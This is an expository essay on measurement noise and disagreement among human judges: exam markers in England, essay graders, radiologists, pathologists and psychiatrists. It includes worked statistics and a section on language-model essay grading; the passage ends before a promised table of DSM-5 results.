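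A defender can reply that three or four people are too few to represent every legitimate view, so two small panels will sample different ones. This is probably true, and it means that an applicant's result depends on which views happened to be on the panel. A funder that values diversity for the reasons Langfeldt gives would need larger panels or would have to pick members by viewpoint.

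## Exam answers and essays marked more than once

Exam boards can give markers far more guidance than editors give referees, because the boards write the questions and can decide in advance what a good answer contains. In the earliest experiments on grading, markers worked without that guidance.

For *Reliability of the Grading of High-School Work in English* (1912), Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent copies of two pupils' English papers to 200 American high schools, and 142 teachers marked them out of 100. The marks ranged from 64 to 98 for one paper and from 50 to 97 for the other. Critics replied that English is a matter of taste, so in 1913 Starch and Elliott repeated the experiment with a geometry paper. Of the 116 marks they received, two were above 90 and one was below 30.

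The range of marks exaggerates the disagreement, because it depends only on the two most extreme markers and tends to widen as more people mark. But 47 of the geometry teachers passed the pupil and 69 failed the pupil, a split too even to come from a few unusual markers. Teachers differed over how much credit a partly correct solution deserved, and some took marks off for untidiness while others considered only the mathematics. Different standards between schools must also have caused some of the spread. Because Starch and Elliott used a single geometry paper, they could not separate level noise from pattern noise.

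In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Paul Diederich, John French and Sydell Carlton studied pattern noise. They asked 53 readers from six occupations, including English teachers, lawyers and business executives, to sort 300 essays by first-year college students into nine grades of merit, using whatever criteria they liked. About a third of the essays received all nine grades, and no essay received fewer than five different grades. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31, close to the reliability of a single NeurIPS or NIH reviewer.

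Diederich and his colleagues then used factor analysis to find readers whose grades tended to rise and fall together, which produced five groups. They used the readers' comments on the essays to work out what each group cared about. The largest group responded mainly to ideas, and another to spelling, punctuation and usage. The other three gave most weight, respectively, to organisation, wording, and a personal quality that the researchers called flavor. An original but badly spelled essay would do well with the first group and poorly with the second, however carefully everyone read it.

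Giving readers a mark scheme that sets how much each quality counts partly remedies this kind of pattern noise, but readers may then agree on the wrong weights.

### How England checks its examiners

In England, pupils take GCSE exams at about 16 and A levels at about 18. Exam boards mark most of the papers on screen, and the regulator, Ofqual, measures the quality of this marking with data the boards already collect through seed items.

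Before marking starts, senior examiners choose some real answers and agree a "definitive" mark for each. These "seed" answers are hidden among the others an examiner marks and typically make up about 5% of the total. If the examiner's mark is within a set tolerance of the definitive one, marking continues. Otherwise, the board may offer guidance, retrain the examiner or stop them from marking. The pupil who wrote the seed answer gets the definitive mark in either case.

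In *Marking consistency metrics* (2018), Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira used 16.4 million such checks from summer 2017 to estimate the probability that a student receives the right grade. For each question, they calculated the average difference between examiners' marks and the definitive marks, and the variance of those differences. They added up the averages, and separately the variances, across all the questions in a qualification to get the likely error in a student's total. For every possible total, they calculated the probability that an error of that size would move the student across a grade boundary. They then averaged these probabilities, giving more weight to totals that more students had obtained.

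The probability of receiving the definitive grade ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. The report's summary presents these figures as results for single qualifications, but its conclusions describe them as medians. If they are medians, some qualifications would fall below 0.52. The probability of receiving either the definitive grade or an adjacent one was above 0.95 for every qualification.

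These figures depend on the seeds. A board that picked only easy answers as seeds would appear to have excellent examiners, and an examiner who remembers a seed is no longer judging it independently. The definitive mark may also be wrong. Rhead and colleagues suspect an error when most examiners agree on a different mark.

Ofqual checked the method with a more direct experiment, reported in *Marking consistency studies*. For each of 23 exam papers, Holmes, Morin and colleagues had a team of up to eight examiners each mark the same 100 scripts. Marks varied a little more than the seed data implied, but largely the same papers had inconsistent marking. Both methods probably understate how much hired examiners disagree. After the experiment, the principal examiner for each paper rated the others' work, and the researchers dropped anyone rated "problematic". They kept all 24 mathematics examiners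 but dropped four of the eight on one English literature paper. Live monitoring would have stopped some of these examiners too, but the principal examiner's own marks were the standard, so the exclusions removed people who departed from those marks.

### How small errors become wrong grades

A grade of 0.52 reliability sounds like the work of careless examiners, but modest errors are enough if grades are narrow. Suppose marking errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 marks and no bias, and that students' true marks are spread evenly within a grade. The chance of the right grade depends on k, the width of the grade divided by the standard deviation of the error:

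probability of the right grade = 2Φ(k) − 1 − (2/k) × (φ(0) − φ(k))

Here Φ(k) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below k, and φ(k) is the height of the curve at k. A grade 6 marks wide has k = 2, which gives 0.954 − 0.345 = 0.61. A grade 12 marks wide has k = 4, which gives 1.000 − 0.199 = 0.80.

| Student's true mark | Grade 6 marks wide | Grade 12 marks wide |
|---|---|---|
| On a grade boundary | 48% | 50% |
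| 3 marks from the nearer boundary | 68% | 84% |
| 6 marks from both boundaries | – | 95% |
| Average over the grade | 61% | 80% |

With the same marking errors, examiners give 39% of students the wrong grade in the exam with narrow grades and 20% in the exam with wide ones. A student on a boundary has about an even chance of getting the wrong grade in either exam, but fewer students are near a boundary when grades are wide. Halving the size of the examiners' errors would help exactly as much as doubling the width of the grades.

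Each grade covers a narrow range of marks when students' marks bunch together, so narrow grades are another effect of restricted range. Part of the gap between mathematics and English may therefore come from how well the exam papers spread students out. Rhead and colleagues regard that spread as a matter of exam design more than of marking.

Combining papers makes grades more reliable. If a qualification consists of three papers, each with grades 6 marks wide and an error of 3 marks, its grades are 18 marks wide. The error grows only to 3 × √3 = 5.2 marks, because a generous mark on one paper often offsets a harsh one on another. The chance of the right grade rises from 61% to 77%. Ofqual's data show the same pattern, with lower average probabilities on single papers, about 0.88 in mathematics and 0.45 in English language and literature. The calculation assumes independent errors, which is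 reasonable when different people mark different questions. If one severe examiner marks everything, the errors add up.

A marking system can place almost every student within one grade of the right one and still misgrade a large minority, so the high figure for adjacent grades is less reassuring than it looks. In the example with grades 6 marks wide, over 99% of students are that close, but 39% get the wrong grade.

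A one-grade difference matters most at the pass mark, because pupils in England who miss it in GCSE English generally have to keep studying the subject. The Observer's *Nearly 40,000 pupils forced to resit GCSE English* reports research suggesting that many thousands of these pupils would have passed if senior examiners had awarded their grades. The count leaves out the opposite error, where an examiner who is slightly too generous passes a pupil whom a senior examiner would have failed.

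### Whether an answer can deserve two marks

Ofqual has responded to the low figures by arguing that an answer may have more than one legitimate mark. If two good examiners give an essay 14 and 16 out of 20, and both can justify their marks under the mark scheme, counting one as an error is too strict. Rhead and colleagues say that the probabilities would be "somewhat higher" if legitimate alternatives counted as correct. They could not say how much higher, because the boards record only one definitive mark for each seed.

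The regulator has kept to this position. In a letter to an MP, Ofqual (2025) described marking as "generally good across the system" and comparable with that of other countries. The international evidence is rough. Rhead and colleagues compared English examiners' marking of six-mark questions with published studies from elsewhere, in which markers agreed exactly between 46% and 75% of the time. England's rates were within that range and hardly changed between 2013 and 2017. *Principles of AI use in marking*, an Ofqual working paper by Williamson (2026), restates the argument about legitimate marks and recommends the word "agreement" over "accuracy" for subjective questions, because a senior examiner's mark for an essay is not an objectively correct answer.

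The reply is right about accuracy, since an examiner who gives 14 has not necessarily made a mistake, but it doesn't show that the marking is reliable. If the pass mark is 15, the student's result depends on which of two competent people read the essay. Williamson cites the assessment researcher Paul Newton, who argues that the public tolerates random error more readily than bias because random error favours nobody. That is true before the exam, but afterwards particular students have lost a grade because of random error.

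Appeals do not show how many exam marks are wrong. In the summer of 2025, boards reviewed the marking of 513,045 of the 17.5 million exam components (such as individual papers) and corrected 198,880, according to EdCentral. That is about 1% of all components but 38.8% of those reviewed. Dennis Sherwood, a longstanding critic of exam grading, asks how many mistakes remain in the roughly 97% of marks that nobody reviewed, and argues that the true share of grades with errors may be alarmingly high (Sherwood (2026), in *How many exam grades include marking errors?*).

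Schools tend to request a review when a mark looks wrong or a student has just missed a grade, so 38.8% is probably higher than the error rate for exams in general. The 1% figure is too low unless every unreviewed mark was right. Reviewers are supposed to correct errors, not replace a defensible mark with one they prefer, so both figures leave out most of the disagreement that the seed items detect. Re-marking a random sample would be far more informative.

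### Points, levels and paired comparisons

Marking methods differ in how much judgment they require from the examiner. In points-based marking, the scheme lists elements that earn credit, and the examiner counts those present in the answer. In levels-based marking, the examiner decides which of several descriptions best fits the answer, then picks a mark within that level. The scheme may describe separate qualities, such as argument and expression, or the examiner may judge the answer as a whole.

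Short questions with points-based schemes produce very consistent marks. The 2016 edition of *Marking consistency metrics* includes 2.19 million checks on physics questions from 2015, most of them worth six marks or fewer. Examiners gave exactly the definitive mark 94.7% of the time and were within one mark 99.4% of the time. The other marks were split almost evenly between too harsh and too generous. Across subjects, exact agreement fell steeply as questions were worth more marks.

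Physics questions differ from history essays in much more than their mark schemes, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the marking method. An exam board also could not safely convert everything to points. Giving a mark for each relevant fact in a history essay would make examiners agree, but it would reward a list of facts over an argument. Rhead and colleagues warn against holding all subjects to one standard of consistency, because that would push exams towards questions that are easy to mark.

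Comparative judgment avoids marks altogether. A judge reads two essays and picks the better one, many judges do this for many pairs, and a statistical model turns the choices into a scale. In the usual model, an essay of quality a beats one of quality b with this probability:

probability that a wins = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

An essay one unit better than its rival wins 73% of the time, and an essay two units better wins 88% of the time. Judges never award a mark, so differences in how severe or lenient they are have no effect, which eliminates level noise. Pattern noise remains, because one of Diederich's readers who prized ideas and another who prized spelling would still choose different winners.

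Comparative judgment can be highly reliable if judges make enough comparisons. Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis on the Reliability of Comparative Judgement*, found that each essay needs 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70. For 100 essays that means 500 to 700 comparisons, and since each involves two essays, the judges together read at least ten times as much as a single marker would. The average grade from ten of Diederich's uninstructed readers would have a reliability of 0.82 by the Spearman–Brown formula. Much of the reliability of comparative judgment may therefore come from the number of readings, as with double marking, and not from the comparisons.

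To save effort, some systems choose pairs adaptively, matching essays that have done about equally well so far, since close comparisons should be the most informative. Tom Bramley showed in *Investigating the Reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (2015) that this inflates the reliability the system reports. In his simulations, the reliability coefficient could be high even when the judges chose at random.

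Suppose judges decide every pair by tossing a coin. Half the essays win in the first round, and the system then matches winners with winners and losers with losers. An essay that wins again has beaten another apparent winner, so the model rates it even higher. The system rarely pairs it with an early loser, though such a contest might have shown that its wins were luck. The ratings spread out, and the reliability formula counts the spread as real differences in quality. High coefficients from adaptive studies are therefore poor evidence of reliability. A safer test is to give the same essays to two separate groups of judges and correlate the results, which is essentially the design of the NeurIPS experiment.

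### Language models as graders

Automated essay scoring is decades old. Older systems measure features such as vocabulary and sentence length, and are trained on human-marked essays to combine them into a score. A large language model can mark an essay from a written mark scheme, without training on that question. This would suit English exams, where boards write new questions each year and almost never test them in advance, so there are no marked answers to train on. But Williamson notes that systems trained for one question still tend to outperform general ones.

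*Can AI Grade Your Essays?* (Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared five language models with 37 teachers on 20 essays by German pupils. The best model, OpenAI's o1, had a correlation of 0.74 with the teachers' overall scores. Its scores varied when it graded the same essay again, with an intraclass correlation of 0.80, so these systems have something like occasion noise. The models did better on language than on content and tended to be generous. *Grading Exams Using Large Language Models* (Jonas Flodén, 2025) compared ChatGPT 3.5's grades with teachers' grades on three master's-level exams. The grades were the same in 30% of cases and adjacent in another 45%. Both studies used models that are now well out of date, so current systems may well agree with teachers more closely.

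Flodén thinks it quite possible that two teachers would differ as much as ChatGPT and the teacher did. Developers often make a similar comparison and call a system good enough if it agrees with human markers as closely as they agree with one another. An invented example shows how this test can fail. Suppose that essay quality and length are unrelated, and that human marks have a variance of 100, of which 20 comes from essay quality, 30 from all markers' shared preference for long essays, and 50 from each marker's own noise.

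| Pair of graders | Correlation between their marks |
|---|---|
| Two human markers | 0.50 |
| A human marker and a program that only measures length | 0.55 |
| A human marker and a perfect judge of quality | 0.45 |

The program that measures length passes the test that the perfect judge fails. Two humans agree partly because they share a bias, but each one's independent noise lowers their agreement. The program reproduces the bias without the noise, so it matches a typical human better than another human does. Real markers are presumably less influenced by length, but developers still face a temptation to use it. Williamson points out that including irrelevant features such as length can bring a system's marks closer to human ones. She concludes that agreement with human marks "alone is insufficient" to show that marks are valid.

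A grader can agree with teachers on ordinary essays and still reward padding or ignore a reversed conclusion. A better test is to change an essay in ways that should or should not affect its mark, then compare the marks. In *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Donald Powers and colleagues invited experts to try to fool an automated scorer. One of them repeated the same few paragraphs 37 times and received the top score.

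Consistent marking, like agreement between markers, does not prove that the marks are correct. In 2026 Ofqual fined Cambridge English £875,000 over its computer-marked IELTS tests, which many people take for visas or university entrance. The system marked 93,865 responses wrongly over two years, and 21,717 people later received a corrected overall score. Because it used fixed lists of acceptable answers and no machine learning, marking the responses again with the same rules would have reproduced the errors.

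For now, Ofqual does not allow AI to be the only marker in the exams it regulates. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) calls the technology "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking" and cites bias, inaccuracy and the difficulty of explaining a mark to a student who challenges it. The rules also require human judgment, so greater accuracy alone would not satisfy them. Ofqual is more hopeful about using AI to train examiners and check their work. Williamson describes an arrangement in which a person and an AI system mark the same answer separately, and a reviewer looks at it if the marks differ widely. This could catch many individual mistakes, but an answer that both misjudge in the same way would not be reviewed.

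## X-rays, scans and tissue slides read by several doctors

Medical images let researchers measure accuracy as well as reliability, because a patient either has lung cancer or does not, whereas an essay's correct mark is whatever senior examiners agree it is. The usual method is the reader study, in which several doctors independently read the same set of images, sometimes twice.

### Chest X-rays in the 1940s

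American health officials who X-rayed whole populations for tuberculosis wanted to know whether miniature films worked as well as full-size ones. *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* (Yerushalmy, 1947) describes a comparison at a Veterans' Administration institution, where about 1,200 people each had four chest X-rays in different formats. Five radiologists and chest specialists met several times to agree on terms, then read all the films. Two to three months later, they reread the full-size celluloid films, which were the usual standard.

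From the same 1,256 full-size films, one reader picked out 50 people with signs of tuberculosis and another picked out 100. Readers were also inconsistent with themselves. One of them read the full-size films twice and, the first time, missed 22% of the cases found the second time. The same reader found tuberculosis on 59 full-size films but missed it on 27% of the same people's 35-mm films. Most of those misses could have come from the reader's own inconsistency rather than the smaller format.

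Yerushalmy's remedy was to pool all 20 readings of each person, from five readers and four formats.

| Positive readings out of 20 | People |
|---|---|
| None | about 990 |
| 1 to 5 | 171 |
| 6 to 10 | 29 |
| 11 to 19 | 41 |
| All 20 | 21 |

At least one reading was positive for 262 people, but only 21 had lesions that every reader saw on every film. Yerushalmy counted the 62 people whose readings were mostly positive as the true cases. By that standard the four formats were about equally good. The readings of these 62 were consistent with a simple model in which no reader misses those 21 cases and each reading has a 27.6% chance of missing each of the other 41.

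That miss rate is probably too low for subtle disease, because the calculation counts anyone whose lesion most readers overlooked as healthy and so leaves out the hardest cases. Even so, the results worried Yerushalmy enough to recommend, in *Problems in Radiological Interpretation* (1949), that two competent people read every survey film independently. In *Errors and fallibility in radiology*, Lysen traces the modern view of radiologists as fallible observers to this period and argues that this view contributed to later promises of automation.

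Better equipment has not removed the problem. Berlin (2014), in *Radiologic errors past present and future*, describes a study published in 2010 in which three specialists in abdominal imaging reread CT examinations from a set of 90. They disagreed with their colleagues' earlier readings 26% of the time and with their own 32% of the time. Berlin calls this almost identical to what the radiologist Leo Henry Garland found 60 years earlier. The specialists disagreed with their own readings at least as often as with their colleagues', so their disagreements probably came more from occasion noise than from lasting differences between them, though three readers are too few to be sure.

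### Mammograms

The best-known study of mammograms showed lasting differences between radiologists more clearly. Joann Elmore and colleagues (1994) gave ten radiologists 150 mammograms taken in 1987. Biopsies had confirmed breast cancer in 27 of the women, and the other 123 had no sign of it after three years. *Variability of radiologists' mammographic interpretations and recommendations for management* (Howard, 1994), a thesis on the same experiment, reports that one radiologist called 16% of the films normal and another 61%.

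Researchers measure a reader's accuracy by sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the reader flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the reader clears. When only the label "suspicious for cancer" counted as a flag, sensitivity ranged from 37% for one radiologist (10 of the 27 cancers) to 85% for another (23 of 27).

The radiologists look worse when judged by their labels than by their advice. Each recommended immediate further tests for at least 74% of the women with cancer, or 20 of the 27. The radiologist who called only ten cancers suspicious must therefore have recommended tests for at least ten more of these women under a milder label. But the radiologists also recommended immediate tests for women without cancer, and the share varied widely, from 11% to 65%.

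Elmore and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of radiologists with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. The median kappa was 0.47, and the median weighted agreement was 78%. In a typical pair that Howard works through, the two radiologists put 71 of the 150 films, or 47%, in the same one of four categories. Counting adjacent categories as two-thirds of a point and categories two steps apart as one-third raised agreement from 47% to 78%. Chance alone would have produced 59.5% weighted agreement, so kappa is (0.78 − 0.595) / (1 − 0.595) = 0.46.

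For 25% of the women in the study, at least one radiologist advised routine follow-up while another advised a biopsy. This figure counts a disagreement between any two of the ten radiologists, who form 45 pairs. For a randomly chosen pair, the rate was 3%. That is a better guide to how often the advice a woman receives would switch between routine follow-up and biopsy if a different radiologist read her films. In 2% of comparisons in which both radiologists advised a biopsy, they named different breasts, so their apparent agreement was false.

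When the radiologists reread the films five months later, they agreed more with their own earlier verdicts than with one another's, because each had settled habits that differed from the others'. Memory can explain little of this, since seven of the ten had not noticed that they were seeing the same films again.

Even biopsy is an imperfect standard here, because doctors diagnosed five of the 27 cancers more than a year after the mammogram, and some of those may have been too small to see in 1987. If so, no reader could have reached 100% sensitivity. Nearly one woman in five in the study had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening, so the radiologists may behave somewhat differently in their normal work.

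### Equal skill, different thresholds

Radiologists with the same skill can disagree often if they differ in how much suspicion they require before calling a woman back. Differences in skill are another possible cause, and Kopans (1994) wrote in *The Accuracy of Mammographic Interpretation*, an editorial on these results, that a range of skill among doctors "should come as no surprise".

Suppose two radiologists always agree on how suspicious a film looks, measured on a numerical scale. Scores average 0 for healthy women and 2 for women with cancer, and in both groups they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One radiologist recalls every woman who scores above 0.5, and the other recalls only those who score above 1.5. The last two rows apply these thresholds to 10,000 hypothetical women, 50 of whom have cancer.

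| | Recalls above 0.5 | Recalls above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 93% | 69% |
| Specificity | 69% | 93% |
| Cancers found | 47 | 35 |
| Healthy women recalled | 3,070 | 665 |

The two radiologists disagree about 24% of the women, although they see the same thing in every film. The cautious radiologist finds 12 more cancers and recalls about 2,400 more healthy women, or 200 for each extra cancer. Whether the extra recalls are justified depends on how one weighs a missed cancer against needless tests and worry.

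Researchers measure skill separately from the threshold by using the area under the ROC curve, a graph of sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a reader finds a randomly chosen cancer film more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Both radiologists in the example have an area of 0.92.

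Howard found that radiologists with high sensitivity often recommended immediate tests for many women without cancer, as different thresholds would predict. In the mid-1990s, 108 radiologists from 50 accredited American centres read the same 79 screening mammograms. Their sensitivities differed by as much as 40 percentage points or more, and their rates of recommending biopsy for healthy women by 45 or more. The areas under their ROC curves differed by at most 11 points, so much of the variation came from thresholds. But skill varied too, since 11 points is a substantial difference on a scale that effectively runs from 50 (chance) to 100 (perfect).

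Evidence from everyday practice also suggests that differing thresholds explain only part of the variation between radiologists. OBG Management's *Do radiologists vary widely how they interpret diagnostic mammograms* (2008) summarises a study of 123 radiologists and 35,895 mammograms of women with a symptom or sign of breast cancer. Sensitivity ranged from 27% to 100%, and it varied substantially even among radiologists with similar false-positive rates. If radiologists differed only in their thresholds, those with the same false-positive rate would have the same sensitivity. Luck must account for some of the spread, since each radiologist read fewer than 300 of these mammograms on average, and only some of those women had cancer.

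Readers also have different thresholds for recommending follow-up after they find something. In *Reader variability in identifying pulmonary nodules* (2012), radiologists looked for possible lung cancers on chest X-rays. When they reported a suspicious nodule, they advised a CT scan, a PET scan or a biopsy in 52% to 100% of cases, depending on the reader. For patients who had cancer, the range was only 82% to 94%.

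### Biopsy slides

A doctor who suspects cancer on a scan orders a biopsy, and a pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope. Researchers then treat the pathologist's report as the correct answer when they score the radiologist. The report is also a human judgment, and its reliability depends heavily on the diagnosis.

A large study of breast biopsies, led by Elmore and published in 2015, tested this directly. The cases ran from harmless tissue through atypia (abnormal cells that fall short of cancer) and ductal carcinoma in situ, or DCIS (cancerous cells still confined to a milk duct), to invasive cancer. *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures* describes how the project set its reference diagnoses. Three experienced pathologists read 240 biopsies independently, then held meetings and webinars until they agreed on each diagnosis. Practising pathologists from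 eight American states each read a set of 60.

In *Progress in Medicine* (2015), the pathologist Andrew Beck chose this study as the year's most important paper on cancer biology. Agreement in the study was 96% for invasive cancer but 48% for atypia. *Lost in digitization*, a review of diagnosis from slides on a screen, includes a breast study in which agreement was 94% for invasive cancer and 37% for atypia.

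Pathologists also contradict themselves about borderline tissue. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites figures for pathologists who saw the same breast material again after several months. They repeated their diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of DCIS, but for only 53% of atypia, barely higher than the 48% agreement with the panel. The two atypia percentages are not strictly comparable, since the first is probably based on slides that the pathologist called atypia and the second on slides that the panel did. Still, much of the disagreement appears to be occasion noise, because pathologists with different but stable ideas of atypia should agree with themselves far more often.

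Agreement also varies within DCIS. *Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology* reports good agreement on high-grade DCIS but only moderate agreement on low and intermediate grades. According to *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?*, a review of 12 studies found kappas from 0.23 to 0.78 for features of DCIS grading, most of them below 0.60. This uncertainty also affects the mammogram study, where at least six of the 27 confirmed cancers were intraductal, another name for DCIS.

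Skin biopsies present the same difficulty. A companion project on moles and melanomas, whose main results appeared in 2017, used 240 cases in five sets of 48. *Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging* explains that pathologists from ten states read the same glass slides twice, at least eight months apart, and chose from more than 50 diagnostic terms. The researchers then sorted the terms into five classes, from benign moles (class I) to more advanced invasive melanomas (class V). *Molecular Biomarkers for Melanoma Screening, Diagnosis and Prognosis* notes that pathologists are most likely to reproduce a diagnosis at the two ends of this scale.

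Experts also disagree with one another. *Dysplastic Nevi and Superficial Borderline Atypical Melanocytic Lesions* reports a mean weighted kappa of about 0.70 among 16 dermatopathologists, all reputed experts in melanocytic lesions, who classified 48 of them. Weighted kappa gives partial credit, so two experts who place a lesion in neighbouring classes count as mostly agreeing.

Overall agreement in these studies depends on the proportion of borderline cases. If pathologists agree on 96% of invasive cancers and 48% of atypia, a set with nine cancers for every case of atypia gives 91% agreement, while a set with equal numbers gives 72%. Study sets usually contain more difficult cases than a pathologist's normal workload, so their overall figures understate agreement in practice. The figure for each category is more informative, because a high overall figure can hide how often pathologists disagree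 about a patient with a borderline lesion.

### When a panel defines the truth

The 48% for atypia measures agreement with three particular pathologists, although it is often taken as a measure of accuracy. If those three required slightly less abnormality than most pathologists do before calling tissue atypical, pathologists who applied the usual standard would seem to miss atypia, and the study alone cannot show who was right.

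A patient's later outcome does not always show which doctor was right. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 experts from Britain and Ireland reviewed ten breast biopsies on which local pathologists had failed to agree. All ten women had further tissue removed, which contained no atypia or cancer, and their next mammograms were normal. But atypia is mainly a sign of raised future risk, and the first biopsy may have removed all of it, so these good outcomes are compatible with atypia having been either present or absent in that biopsy.

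A panel's answer also depends on how its members combine their opinions. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compares two ways of doing this, using photographs of the retina, which doctors examine for damage caused by diabetes. Three retina specialists graded each image independently on a five-point scale, then discussed every image they disagreed on until they reached a consensus, a process called adjudication. The table compares the consensus on 1,813 images with the majority vote before discussion.

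| Consensus grade | Images | Majority vote had given the same grade |
|---|---|---|
| No disease | 1,478 | 99% |
| Mild | 125 | 50% |
| Moderate | 144 | 82% |
| Severe | 50 | 72% |
| Proliferative (the most advanced) | 16 | 94% |

The two methods gave the same grade to 94% of images, and weighted kappa was 0.91. Kappa is high partly because this version weights errors by the square of their size, so a one-step error counts a sixteenth as much as a four-step error. Yet half of the mild cases had a different grade before discussion. Of the 210 cases that the specialists finally called moderate or worse, the vote had graded 25 as mild or healthy.

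Discussion made the grade more severe on 97 images and less severe on 16. If the consensus is right, the vote's errors were mostly grades that were too mild, which is bias and not just noise. Two of three specialists could easily overlook the same tiny lesion, and the eye was then recorded as healthy even though the third had seen it.

Krause and colleagues used the consensus to test software that grades retinal images. For moderate or worse disease, an earlier version had an area under the ROC curve of 0.952 against the majority vote and 0.942 against the consensus. An improved version scored 0.986 against both. On the same images, the measured improvement was 0.034 against the majority vote and 0.044 against the consensus. Developers who test against labels that take less work to produce, such as a majority vote, may misjudge how much better a new system is.

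Adjudication is probably the better method, but it has weaknesses. The specialists did not discuss images on which all three initially agreed, so any error all three made remains in the consensus. Krause and colleagues also measured each specialist's accuracy against the consensus that the specialist had helped to define, which should favour the specialists over other readers. Even so, each specialist alone detected only 74% to 82% of the moderate or worse cases, similar to the 75% to 76% detected by three general ophthalmologists who had no part in the consensus.

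Krause and colleagues had only one panel, and they suggest comparing different adjudication groups next. This matters because in the NIH experiment with four grant panels, discussion increased agreement within panels but not between them. Retina specialists have firmer evidence to discuss than grant reviewers do. Once someone points out that the same dark spot appears in image after image, a second panel would presumably also conclude that it is dust on the lens. It is less certain that it would draw the line between moderate and severe disease in the same place.

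### What is visible and where a category begins

After the mammogram experiment, eight of the ten radiologists met to discuss six films they had disagreed on. Howard sorted their explanations into three groups. Sometimes a reader had not seen an abnormality. Sometimes readers saw the same abnormality but described it differently, for instance when some called specks of calcium harmless and others called them suspicious. Sometimes they agreed on the description but not on how worrying it was.

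All three causes of disagreement appeared in the readings of one film, from a woman who did not have cancer. Three radiologists had called it normal, one probably benign, four indeterminate and two suspicious. One who had called it normal was "fairly shocked" at the meeting to notice that the two breasts looked different. Another had seen the difference and thought it tolerable, while a third had taken it for cancer. A fourth was concerned mainly about some calcium specks, which others considered benign. The radiologists gave these explanations afterwards, and the films were chosen because they had caused trouble, so the explanations do not show how common each cause is.

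In the retinal study, a retina specialist reviewed the 193 images on which the majority vote of the three ophthalmologists differed from the consensus, and assigned a cause to each. In 74 cases (38%), the ophthalmologists had overlooked a lesion, usually a microaneurysm, which is a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. In 92 (48%), the dispute was over what a mark was, such as a speck of dust, a microaneurysm or a small bleed. Only 26 (13%) concerned how extensive the damage was. By this rough count, most of the disagreements were about what was in the picture rather than where to draw the line between grades.

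That may understate the importance of the boundaries between grades. The retina specialists all used the same published scale, but they began with noticeably different ideas of where those boundaries lay. Many of their disagreements disappeared once they had worked out more precise definitions, and by the end they considered their grading more exact than everyday clinical practice.

They had a similar problem with swelling at the centre of the retina, which they judged from fatty deposits nearby. Some referred a patient if the deposits lay within two disc diameters of the centre (the disc is where the optic nerve enters the eye), and others only if they lay within one. Krause and colleagues chose one diameter for the test images, although they had tuned the software on images graded with two. An agreed distance settles disagreements about deposits that all the readers have seen, but not disagreements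 that arise because a reader has overlooked them.

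## Psychiatric diagnoses repeated by a second clinician

Psychiatrists diagnose depression and schizophrenia from what patients tell them and how patients behave. No test comparable to a biopsy exists for either condition, so to check these diagnoses, researchers have relied heavily on whether a second clinician would make the same one.

In *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (1962), Beck, Ward and colleagues had pairs of psychiatrists independently examine 153 patients. Each pair's diagnoses were compared, and they specifically matched for 54% of the patients. When both psychiatrists said they were certain, they agreed 81% of the time. Confidence was therefore a useful sign, but in nearly a fifth of these cases at least one confident psychiatrist was wrong.

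The same team, Ward and colleagues, sorted the reasons for disagreement into three groups in *The Psychiatric Nomenclature* (1962). Patients who gave the two psychiatrists different information accounted for 5% of the disagreements. Differences between the psychiatrists, such as how they interviewed or how much weight they gave a symptom, accounted for 32.5%. The remaining 62.5% came from the classification itself, which had vague criteria, demanded very fine distinctions and made psychiatrists choose one main disorder for patients who seemed to have two. However, the psychiatrists helped to explain their own disagreements and may have found it easier to blame the classification than themselves.

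A project from around 1970 showed that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British psychiatrists, who more often diagnosed mood disorders (described in Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026, *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*). Two psychiatrists from the same country could therefore agree because they had learned the same habits.

*A Re-analysis of the Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis* (Spitzer and Fleiss, 1974) expressed the agreement in earlier studies as kappas, and the low values strengthened the case for reform. Robert Spitzer later led the work on DSM-III (1980), the third edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. It replaced loose descriptions with explicit criteria, which list the symptoms of each disorder and specify how many a patient must have. Boberg and colleagues compare the kappas from 1974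 with those from the trials of DSM-III and DSM-5.

| | 1974 re-analysis | DSM-III trials | DSM-5 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Mood disorders | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.56 for bipolar I disorder, 0.28 for major depression |
| Anxiety | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder |

The trials differed in much more than the edition of the diagnostic manual, so changes to the manual may not explain why diagnoses seemed reliable by 1980, with explicit criteria, and unreliable again three decades later.

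### The DSM-5 field trials

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (2013) reports that 279 clinicians at 11 academic centres interviewed 2,246 patients, and that a different clinician interviewed over 86% of them again. The second interview took place between four hours and two weeks after the first, so patients had little time to recover or fall ill. The clinicians did not know the patients' previous diagnoses. They interviewed in their usual way, then went through the criteria on a computerised checklist. Each centre recruited extra patients with rarer disorders and corrected for this in the calculations.

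*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reports kappas for the 23 diagnoses that had enough patients for a reasonably precise estimate. Fourteen had a kappa of at least 0.40, six were between 0.20 and 0.39, and three were below 0.20.

Kappa can be converted into a patient's chances. If a share P of patients has the diagnosis, and both clinicians make it equally often, then:

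chance of the diagnosis from the second clinician, if the first made it = kappa + P × (1 − kappa)

chance of the diagnosis from the second clinician, if the first did not = P × (1 − kappa)

The last two columns apply these formulas to the adult results, using the average prevalence across the centres that tested each diagnosis. These figures are rough because kappa and prevalence both varied between centres.

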